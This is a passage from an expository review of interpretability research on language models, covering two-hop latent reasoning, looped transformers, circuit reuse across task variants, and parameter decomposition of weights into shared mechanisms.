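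In a more realistic test, they trained Llama3-8B further to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several implementations of many functions. Training on other implementations of the same function raised accuracy substantially, while training on different functions helped only a little. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern. The researchers don't claim that equivalence explains all of the improvement, because they couldn't control the other differences between the programs.

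### Why knowing both facts can fail

A model can learn two facts perfectly and still fail a question that combines them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed this with an invented world of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact and on many two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, so it learned the other 5% only as single facts.

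Accuracy on new questions built from the 95% eventually became almost perfect, after about 50 times as many steps as it took the model to fit its training data. This delayed generalization, or grokking, also occurs in modular addition. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts from the 5% was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues found that, in the successful method, the lower layers look up the first fact and hold the linking entity at layer 5. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Because the lower and upper layers have different weights, the model needs a second copy, in the upper layers, of any fact it uses in the second step. Storing that copy doesn't reduce the training loss if the fact never comes second in a training example.

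Two copies of every fact still take less room than a table of answers. The copies need at most 80,000 entries, while a table of the 273,600 two-hop training questions and the single facts needs 313,600. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the model switches from memorizing answers to looking up facts because lookup is more efficient, as in modular addition. In their experiments, the speed of the switch depended on the number of two-hop questions per fact, not on the total size of the training set.

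Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, removed certain facts from the second step of the training questions but kept them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, while its performance on other questions didn't change.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the experiment with all four combinations of facts. The last column gives the results for a looped model, which runs the same layers twice.

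| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary eight-layer model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From two-hop training questions** | From two-hop training questions | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| **Learned only alone** | From two-hop training questions | Improves later in training | 97% |
| **From two-hop training questions** | Learned only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| **Learned only alone** | Learned only alone | Near chance | 84% |

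So the ordinary model can start from an isolated fact but can't finish with one. Zhang and colleagues located the problem with several tests.

They began with the logit lens, which reads a layer's internal values as if they came from the last layer and shows which token they make most likely. By layer 5, the values at the first relation clearly pointed to the linking entity, and after that layer the answer became more likely at the second relation. This fits the division of labour Wang and colleagues had described.

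They then used patching to test whether the model represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. In terms of the earlier example, they took a two-hop question that passes through Lennon and replaced the layer-5 values for Lennon with values from a different fact that also ends in Lennon. Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still answered correctly when the new values came from a fact used in the two-hop training, and its accuracy on new questions of that kind rose at the same time. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later still, as the model started to handle isolated facts in the first position.

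The first step therefore worked, so the failure was in the second. When the model answers a single question about Lennon's birth city, the lower layers can retrieve Liverpool, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Lennon, so the upper layers must look up his birth city, which training on single facts doesn't teach them to do.

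Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear map from each layer's values to those of the last layer. For single facts, the map from layer 5 was almost exact, as they expected of upper layers that only convert a finished answer. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse. This is consistent with their explanation, but it shows only that the upper layers do something more complicated, not that they look up a fact.

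A further experiment gives stronger support. Only the upper layers were trained on the isolated facts, which were presented as internal values instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed, although this training included no two-hop questions. So the model had lacked a usable copy of the facts in its upper layers.

These results also show that information can be decoded from a network before the network can use it to answer new questions. Ye, Yao and colleagues could decode the linking entity 92% of the time while their model was still memorizing and could not yet answer new two-hop questions. They therefore used a more demanding patching test, in which they moved the linking entity's values from one question into another and checked whether the model applied the second question's relation to that entity. It did so mainly when they made the swap in the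 middle layers, and only after the model had begun to generalize.

### Running the same layers twice

An ordinary transformer shares weights across positions in the text, which helps it treat the columns of a sum alike. A looped transformer also shares them across depth, by sending the input through a block of layers and then sending the result through the same block again. If the block has learned that Lennon came from Liverpool, both passes can use that fact, so the model needs to store it only once.

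Zhang and colleagues' looped model runs its four layers twice, so it does as much computation as the eight-layer model with about half the layer weights. On natural-language questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, the same design scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found the same contrast. An ordinary eight-layer model never correctly answered a question built from two isolated facts, while a four-layer block that ran twice learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data. Running the block four times reduced this to about 2,000. The model first memorized the training questions, then solved new combinations of facts it had practised combining, and only much later combined isolated facts. Models trained on chains of limited length could also follow longer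 ones if the researchers allowed more loops, although too many loops made the answers worse.

It is less clear whether each of these stages brings a new mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues) compared looped-style models before and after grokking and found that they followed the same internal paths on two-hop questions of the familiar kind. If this is right, long training may extend an existing path to more facts instead of building a different one.

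### The right facts in the wrong format

A looped model can still fail on two-hop questions about entities it has seen only in single facts. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) used a harder test with two separate sets of 500 entities. An ordinary looped model learned single facts about both sets but practised two-hop questions about only one. It then correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the practised set and 8.3% of those about the other.

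One pass through the block retrieved every individual fact correctly, so storage wasn't the problem. The first step also worked, since the logit lens assigned a probability of almost 1 to the right linking entity after one pass in both sets. But the vector that carried this entity wasn't very similar to the one the model uses when the entity's name is in the input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.33 for the practised set and 0.27 for the other. The block had learned to process the input vector for Lennon, but its second pass received a different vector for him.

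Fu and colleagues tested this without retraining the model. Between the two passes, they replaced the vector h at the first relation with

(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the normalized input vector of the entity that h favours most. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the unpractised set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both sets approached 100%. This is unusually direct evidence that the model already had a mechanism that would work on the new questions and that only the format kept it from working. DiscoLoop builds a similar correction into the model during training, and it came close to perfect accuracy on both sets.

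The looped models of Zhang and colleagues had less trouble. At the end of the first pass, the linking entity's vector was also closer to its input vector, with a similarity of 0.68. These models were also trained on about seven two-hop questions per practised fact, compared with two in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, which may partly explain why they had less trouble.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data to address the mismatch. In an artificial task, a model can learn "Lennon" as an answer and "Lennon" as part of a question without having to connect the two. They added examples, which they call an identity bridge, in which the input and the correct output were the same entity. Ordinary transformers trained only on single facts and these copying examples then answered two-hop questions,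 with close to 100% accuracy in the simplest version of the task.

The model didn't necessarily take two steps, though. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer network in which each input token adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. For "Imagine, performer, birth city", the score for Liverpool is

W("Imagine", Liverpool) + W("performer", Liverpool) + W("birth city", Liverpool)

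This network has no place to store an intermediate result, so it can answer the question correctly only if "Imagine" itself favours Liverpool. The researchers proved that training with the identity bridge creates such a link in the simplest version of the task when there are many entities, and that training without it gives wrong answers. The link forms because training tends towards weights with shared structure. "Lennon" has to favour both itself and Liverpool, and "Imagine" has to favour Lennon. The weights that share the most structure while meeting these requirements also make "Imagine" favour Liverpool.

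This shortcut works less well when each subject has several first relations that lead to different answers. The subject raises the scores of all its answers, and a relation adds the same amount to an answer's score whatever the subject is, so the right answer doesn't reliably get the highest total. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. A standard GPT-2 model showed a similar drop, which suggests that it used a similar shortcut. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay improved accuracy and also brought the internal vectors for "Imagine, performer" closer to those for "Lennon".

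Both fixes make an entity's output format more compatible with its input format. In the looped model, the correction lets the second pass use facts that the first pass already uses, whereas the identity bridge lets the simplified network answer new combinations correctly without a second step.

### Two-hop questions in large language models

The same fact appears in many of the texts a large model is trained on, so researchers can't tell as easily which combinations of facts the model has already been trained on. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, began to do two-hop reasoning about birth years without writing out the steps. Even then, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were present.

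Larger commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which they had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Greenblatt chose facts that rarely occur together, which makes memorized answers unlikely.

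The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the benefit of adding filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Filler gives a transformer more positions to compute at, but it doesn't send an intermediate result back through the lower layers as a loop would, so the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the model attempts the lookup several times in parallel.

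Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on where it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. This fits the explanation from the small transformers if the natural fact comes second, because pretraining may already have made that fact available in the upper layers.

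Lin and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in pretrained models too. They trained the models further on single facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as "the novel was born in the city of". After the training, the author's birth city was a much more likely completion of this prompt if the models answered the full two-hop question correctly, but only slightly more likely if they still got it wrong. At least some of the correct answers may therefore come from a direct link between the novel and the city, without looking up the author.

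## One task in many forms: which parts of a language model recur?

The two-hop experiments changed the facts in a question but kept its form. Language models also meet one task in many different forms, and researchers can check which internal parts do the work each time. Much of this research uses two small tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) is the formal name for the John-and-Mary task, in which the model has to complete "John gave the drink to" with the other person's name.
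- In entity binding, the model has to keep track of which things belong together. It should continue "The key is in box D and the rose is in box C. Box D contains the" with "key".

Both tasks are easy to vary. An IOI sentence can mention a third person or use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. An entity-binding list can be longer or end with a question about a different box.

### The same attention heads in two tasks

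Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. The prompt might describe a red cup, a green ball and a black pen, then ask for the colour of the ball. The researchers used path patching to find the most important attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, keeping the top 2% at each stage of the search. They found 32 heads across the two tasks, of which 25 (78%) were important in both. Researchers often measure overlap this way, dividing the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one.

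The heads also seemed to do similar jobs. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, such as "John" or "ball", and later heads, called mover heads, copy the answer from the prompt. Between these two steps, inhibition heads in IOI steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas other heads in the colour task steer them towards the right object.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over both right and wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with a fourth head that makes whatever it attends to less likely as the answer. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention requires knowing the wrong answers, so it isn't a practical way to improve the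 model, but it is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap because it tests what the heads do.

Not all tasks overlap this much. Only three of the 18 parts in the circuit for choosing a plausible end date for an event also appeared in the IOI circuit. Overlap also depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten most important for the colour task had none in common. Five of the IOI heads still did the same job in the colour task, so counting shared top heads can miss a similarity in method.

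### One circuit from an average

Merullo and colleagues traced their circuits step by step. Automated methods usually give every connection in the model a score on every prompt. The score s(e, x) estimates how much the answer to prompt x would change if researchers replaced the information passing through connection e. They then average the scores over all n prompts,

S(e) = (s(e, x₁) + s(e, x₂) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n

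and keep the connections with the highest averages, for example the top 5%.

This procedure assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Suppose one connection scores 0.5 on every prompt, while another scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so the method treats them alike. It returns a single circuit even if the model uses two mechanisms.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrated this problem by deliberately mixing tasks. They found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition, one for entity binding and one for an equal mixture of the two. A faithfulness of 1 means a circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every connection ablated. Scores can fall outside this range.

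| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| **Entity binding** | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| **Equal mixture** | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but it is largely two circuits joined together, which its high faithfulness does not reveal. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both.

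Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers used a cruder scoring method on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

### Moving a circuit to another form of its task

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and paired variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the wording. For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance variation between test prompts would explain.

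The 136 pairs below come from three models, but only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested on addition. In sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeated list of names.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IOI** | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| **Entity binding** | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| **Addition** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sequence completion** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
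| **All tasks** | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. One of its largest failures came from changing which item the question asked about. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read lists of eight items and was asked about the eighth, the circuit found on eighth-item questions scored 0.93, but the circuit found on first-item questions scored 0.27. The eighth-item circuit also worked well on first-item questions.

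The model may rely on different cues at different places in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes how a model can retrieve an item by its position in the list, by the label that goes with it, or by a direct pointer to the item. If the model's reliance on each method shifts along the list, a circuit found by testing items at one end could omit parts that matter at the other.

Addition gave a very different result. Both of its failures were tiny, with a loss of about 0.03. The circuits for sums written in symbols and sums written in words overlapped by only 35%, yet each circuit worked almost as well on the other's prompts as the other circuit did. Even circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts typically overlap by only 58%, so some of the difference is probably noise. Across all four tasks, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs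 that transferred one way. This supports the warning from Makou and colleagues that circuits can look different but work alike.

One-way transfer, the most common outcome, is hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on IOI sentences with three people scored 0.98 both on those sentences and on sentences with two people. The circuit found on two-person sentences scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences. The mechanism for three people may contain everything needed for two, plus some extra steps, or the model may use different mechanisms that share enough parts for one of the circuits to work on both variants. Transfer scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what the shared parts do.

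The idea of extra steps has some support. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on altered prompts and found that the model reused it with additional input connections.

Some one-way results may also come from a poor circuit rather than a different mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on three-item entity-binding lists scored 0.41 on those lists, while the circuits found on the six other list lengths each scored at least 0.82 on them. All six pairs count as one-way transfer, but the simplest explanation is that the method failed to find a good circuit for three items.

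The seven pairs that transferred neither way are better evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each of the three models, came from replacing the names in IOI sentences with letters. However, some of the losses were barely large enough to count. In one entity-binding pair, the loss in one direction was 0.059, and the threshold was 0.053.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they recorded which connections had high scores. They then used a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar records, and found a separate circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no task labels.

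Clustering worked less well within tasks, even though the researchers set the number of groups to match the number of variants. It mostly kept the variants apart in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, but the resulting circuits clearly matched the variants in only four of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

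### Blocks recur but neurons vary

The same variation could exist among prompts of a single form. To measure it, Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They used five models with up to 4 billion weights, and six tasks that included addition, IOI, logic problems and science questions. Each circuit contained the top 10% of the model's parts. A task's common set was the parts that appeared in at least half of its circuits. Reuse was the fraction of a prompt's circuit that belonged to this set, averaged over prompts. For example, a circuit with 18 of its 20 parts in the common set has a reuse of 90%.

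Median reuse was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. Both figures depend on the thresholds. If a part has to appear in every prompt's circuit to count as common, average reuse falls to 38.5% for heads and blocks and to almost zero for neurons.

A toy example shows how the same two inputs can use the same blocks but different neurons. Suppose a model has three MLP blocks with four neurons each, and a block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores:

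| Block | Neuron scores on input 1 | Neuron scores on input 2 | Block score on either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 4 | 9 |
| **B** | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| **C** | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

If researchers keep the top third of the blocks, both circuits consist of block A, so the overlap is 100%. If they keep the top third of the neurons, each circuit has four neurons and the overlap is zero.

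Neither answer settles whether the model used the same algorithm. The active neurons in block A might stand for "Mary" on one input and "Anna" on the other, while the model follows the same steps both times. Or the neurons might apply unrelated rules that happen to share a block. We would expect low reuse of neurons if a model adds with many narrow rules, but low reuse doesn't prove that it does. Some researchers split the weights into components instead of using blocks or neurons as units.

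An experiment on IOI suggests that something like the difference between "Mary" and "Anna" does occur. Li and Subramani broke down the internal values of Gemma 2 2B into features similar to those in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name over 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

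### Why the coarse circuits are not specific

High reuse would mean little if the same parts appeared in every task's circuit. Li and Subramani therefore compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. For heads and blocks, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage. For neurons it did 29.4 points more, so the neurons that do recur are fairly specific to their task.

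MLP blocks explain much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of these parts contains 24. Because MLP blocks usually get the highest scores, they make up nearly all of the circuit whatever the task. In the Gemma 2 models, even the circuits for logic problems and IOI were identical.

A block can also have different functions in different tasks. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so tasks that rely on different features can still need the same block. Other shared parts seem to be general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits contained the same 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI. Such parts may be useful for almost any prompt, but we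 learn little from them about how the model adds.

### Different methods and stages of training

The figures above come from a scoring method called EAP-IG. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with another method, RelP, and again found high reuse for heads and blocks (78.4%) and low reuse for neurons (4.5%). But the two methods identified very different heads and blocks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

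Both methods estimate the effect of activation patching without patching each part separately. They take the difference in a part's output between the original prompt and an altered one, and multiply it by a slope, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in that output. The slope at one point can be misleading, so EAP-IG averages it over five points between the altered prompt and the original. RelP calculates the slope with the attention patterns held fixed, among other simplifications. Its estimate therefore leaves out any effect a part has by changing where later heads attend, which is how the inhibition heads in IOI work.

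The disagreement means that changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Neither circuit has to be wrong, since several circuits can each reproduce the same behaviour.

Reuse also changes as a model trains. Li and Subramani measured this in OLMo-2-1B, counting a part as common only if it appeared in at least 95% of a task's circuits, so their results aren't comparable with the 88.6%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. Most of the drop came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens, reuse stayed between 7 and 19% on addition and between 19 and 26% on IOI.

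This doesn't necessarily show a model replacing one general mechanism with many specialized ones. For most of training, the model did little better than guessing on addition and the multiple-choice questions, so its early reuse on those tasks can't reflect a mechanism that solved them. An early model may simply send most inputs through the same few parts.

### What shared parts can show

Overlap between the neurons a model uses for two formats can help predict whether an ability will carry over from one to the other. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The overlap between the most important neurons for digits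 and those for words fell in the same order, from 14.5% for English to 7.8% for Spanish and 6.9% for Italian. Models with more overlap for English also tended to be more accurate in English.

When a model hardly used its digit circuit on an individual problem written in words, its answer was almost always wrong. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but it still often failed. de Varda and colleagues can therefore predict failure more confidently than success. They acknowledge that they can't infer an algorithm from the shared neurons.

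These overlaps are larger than the 3.9% reuse of neurons, perhaps because de Varda and colleagues averaged scores over many problems before comparing formats, which favours neurons that matter often. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also reports that the highest-ranked neurons form a small core shared by symbolic sums, code and word problems, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

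Parts can also recur for reasons other than a shared method, such as a shared answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compares two tasks that both require a yes-or-no answer, so some of the parts they share may only help to produce that answer.

The same part of a model can do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for two styles of prompt, and those shared heads produced the same outputs for both. But when the model used the same head for different tasks, the head's outputs often differed.

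Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, observed such a change while keeping the facts in the prompt fixed. The prompt stated which of the arrows A to B, B to C and A to C were present. The question was either whether a path led from A to C through B or whether an arrow led directly from A to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the researchers slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the effect on later parts of the model. Switching the question more than doubled the effect on one later head and reversed the direction of the effect on another.

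They then tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B on questions about single arrows. They edited the models' early internal values so that the models answered about a different arrow, without changing the written question. Later heads that had responded mainly to the original arrow now responded more to the new one. A list of the important heads could be identical before and after the edit, even though the heads used different facts.

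Shared parts are a reason to look for a shared algorithm, and a lack of them can be a sign that an ability won't carry over. As with the *Polymer* citation, researchers still have to change a shared part and check the effect. Merullo and colleagues did this with the inhibition heads.

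## Splitting a model's weights into parts that many inputs share

One attention head can do different jobs in different tasks, and several heads can share one job, so heads may be the wrong units for describing mechanisms. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into several lists of the same length that add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed that these lists, called parameter components, are the network's mechanisms if they meet three conditions:

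- **Faithfulness:** The components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** Each component contains as little machinery as possible.

The last condition keeps the whole network from counting as a single component that every input needs, but a component can still be spread widely. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. One component could hold all the weights that store this fact, and removing that component should change nothing on inputs that don't involve the fact.

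This makes Mark Xu's question more precise. A network handles a new input with old mechanisms if it also needed each component it needs for that input on some training input, even if it never needed them all on the same one.

### Three components and four inputs

Suppose a tiny network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns two sums, 2a + c and 4b + c. Its weights split into component A (the weight on a), component B (the weight on b) and component C (the two weights on c).

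| Input (a, b, c) | Output | Components needed | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0, 0)** | (2, 0) | A | Yes |
| **(0, 1, 0)** | (0, 4) | B | Yes |
| **(0, 0, 1)** | (1, 1) | C | Yes |
| **(1, 0, 1)** | (3, 1) | A and C | No |

The last input uses familiar components in a new combination. Component B is inactive on this input, so removing any amount of it leaves the output at (3, 1).

Braun and colleagues justify such a split by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. To describe how the network handles an input, we list the components it needs. Picking one out of n components takes log₂ n bits. Recording how strongly it acts takes α bits for each unit of its rank, which is the number of independent patterns it responds to. The total for input x is

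L(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) (log₂ n + α rᵢ)

Here sᵢ(x) is 1 if the network needs component i for input x and 0 if it doesn't, and rᵢ is the component's rank, summed over all the weight matrices. The first term rewards minimality and the second rewards simplicity.

In the example, A, B and C each have rank 1, while the whole weight matrix has rank 2. Over the three training inputs, the split takes 3(log₂ 3 + α) bits and the undivided matrix takes 6α. If α is 8, the split takes about 29 bits and the undivided matrix takes 48, so splitting is better. If α is 1, the split takes about 7.8 bits and the undivided matrix takes 6, so the network counts as one mechanism.

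### From slopes to random and hostile ablations

Computers can't easily minimize this description length directly, because ranks and counts change in jumps. The first method, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, instead minimizes a weighted sum of three smoother quantities. With θ for the network's weights, Pᵢ for the components and f(x | θ) for the output on x, they are:

- Faithfulness: ‖θ − Σᵢ Pᵢ‖², the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components.
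- Minimality: D(f(x | θ), f(x | Σᵢ sᵢ(x) Pᵢ)), the difference between the network's output and the output with only the needed components.
- Simplicity: Σᵢ sᵢ(x) ‖Pᵢ‖ₚᵖ, a smooth substitute for the rank of the needed components.

The method runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network again with only the k components that have the largest estimates, and adjusts them until the output matches that of the first run.

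Removing all the idle components at once is a weak test, though, because a mere table of the training data can pass it. Suppose we invent a component for each training input that produces the right output for that input by itself. We then add one more component, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented ones. Together the components add up to the network's weights, and each input needs only one of them. A stricter test removes idle components only partly, or removes only some of them. The invented components fail this test because those left in place interfere with each other's outputs. Braun and colleagues defined idle by this stricter test, but their method only approximated it with the slopes.

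Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the slopes in June 2025. They listed three problems with the earlier method. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess k in advance, and slopes often misjudge what removing a component would do. Their method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, which respond to one pattern and write one pattern. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together. A small trained function predicts each subcomponent's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

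m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The output has to stay the same throughout, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

Random ablations seldom include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that decompositions trained only on random ablations could fail badly when the ablations were deliberately chosen to do harm. The researchers therefore added an adversary, which searches for the values of r that change the output most, and trained the decomposition to withstand it.

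They also added a new penalty because some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs. The penalty is roughly N log₂(1 + N) for a subcomponent that the network needs N times. It comes to about 149 for one subcomponent needed 30 times, but 120 in total for two needed 15 times each, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

### Networks whose parts are known

Researchers can best check these methods on a network whose true parts they already know. One network that Braun and colleagues used compresses 40 input features into ten hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. The attribution-based method found a component for each feature. The components had almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were 6 or 7% too small.

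Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method again found components for all the functions. When the researchers removed half of the components, the output usually changed only slightly if they kept the ones for the active inputs, and much more if they didn't. A few components had partly taken on a second function, and this happened more often when the network spread the computation over two layers. On a hand-written network, small changes in the method's settings ruined the result, and the researchers present the best decomposition from many runs.

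The stochastic method recovered the true parts of the trained networks and of two harder ones that had defeated its predecessor.

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a two-layer model on random sequences in which a marker appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end. The model has to repeat the token that followed the first marker. The first layer labels that token as the one after a marker, and the second layer uses the label to find it from the final marker's position.

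In an attention layer, query and key weights determine where each position attends, and value weights determine what it copies. Christensen and Smith found one subcomponent in each of these matrices except the second layer's value matrix, which carries the answer. That matrix had 11 subcomponents, about five of which were active at a time. The model had a vocabulary of 128 tokens, so different answers must use different combinations of the same subcomponents.

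### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on part of the Pile. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and 9,972 of these came into use. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents per token, or about 2% of those in use.

The next table gives the model's loss under different ablations.

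| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| **Original** | 2.71 |
| **All subcomponents kept whole** | 2.72 |
| **Less important subcomponents shrunk at random** | 2.84 |
| **Only subcomponents with importance above 0** | 2.94 |
| **Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5** | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training computation, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the subcomponents marked as needed miss much of what the model learned afterwards.

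For example, one subcomponent in the second layer's query matrix responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". But it usually matters only when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", and not when it follows "she" or "they". This is because a query has no effect unless it matches a key, and this one matches two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". Together, the query and key subcomponents direct attention from the verb back to the earlier word, mostly through one head but partly through a second. The match is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers didn't trace how later layers use the result, but "it is" and "there is" tend to precede different kinds of text.

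This mechanism can work on any new sentence with a suitable verb and pronoun. To see how much two sentences share, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". They found 150 for the first and 160 for the second, and 95 subcomponents appeared in both sets at the same positions. The shared ones include a path from the verb "lost" to pronouns in general. The subcomponents that pass on the information that "princess" is female appear only in the first set. Li and Subramani found a similar division between features for a sentence template and features for the names in it.

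A much smaller set can be misleading. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. They also worked for "The lady lost". But when the adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. The model therefore uses far more than those six, including some that suppress competing answers. Even with the set of 150, the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443.

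### Would another split give other mechanisms?

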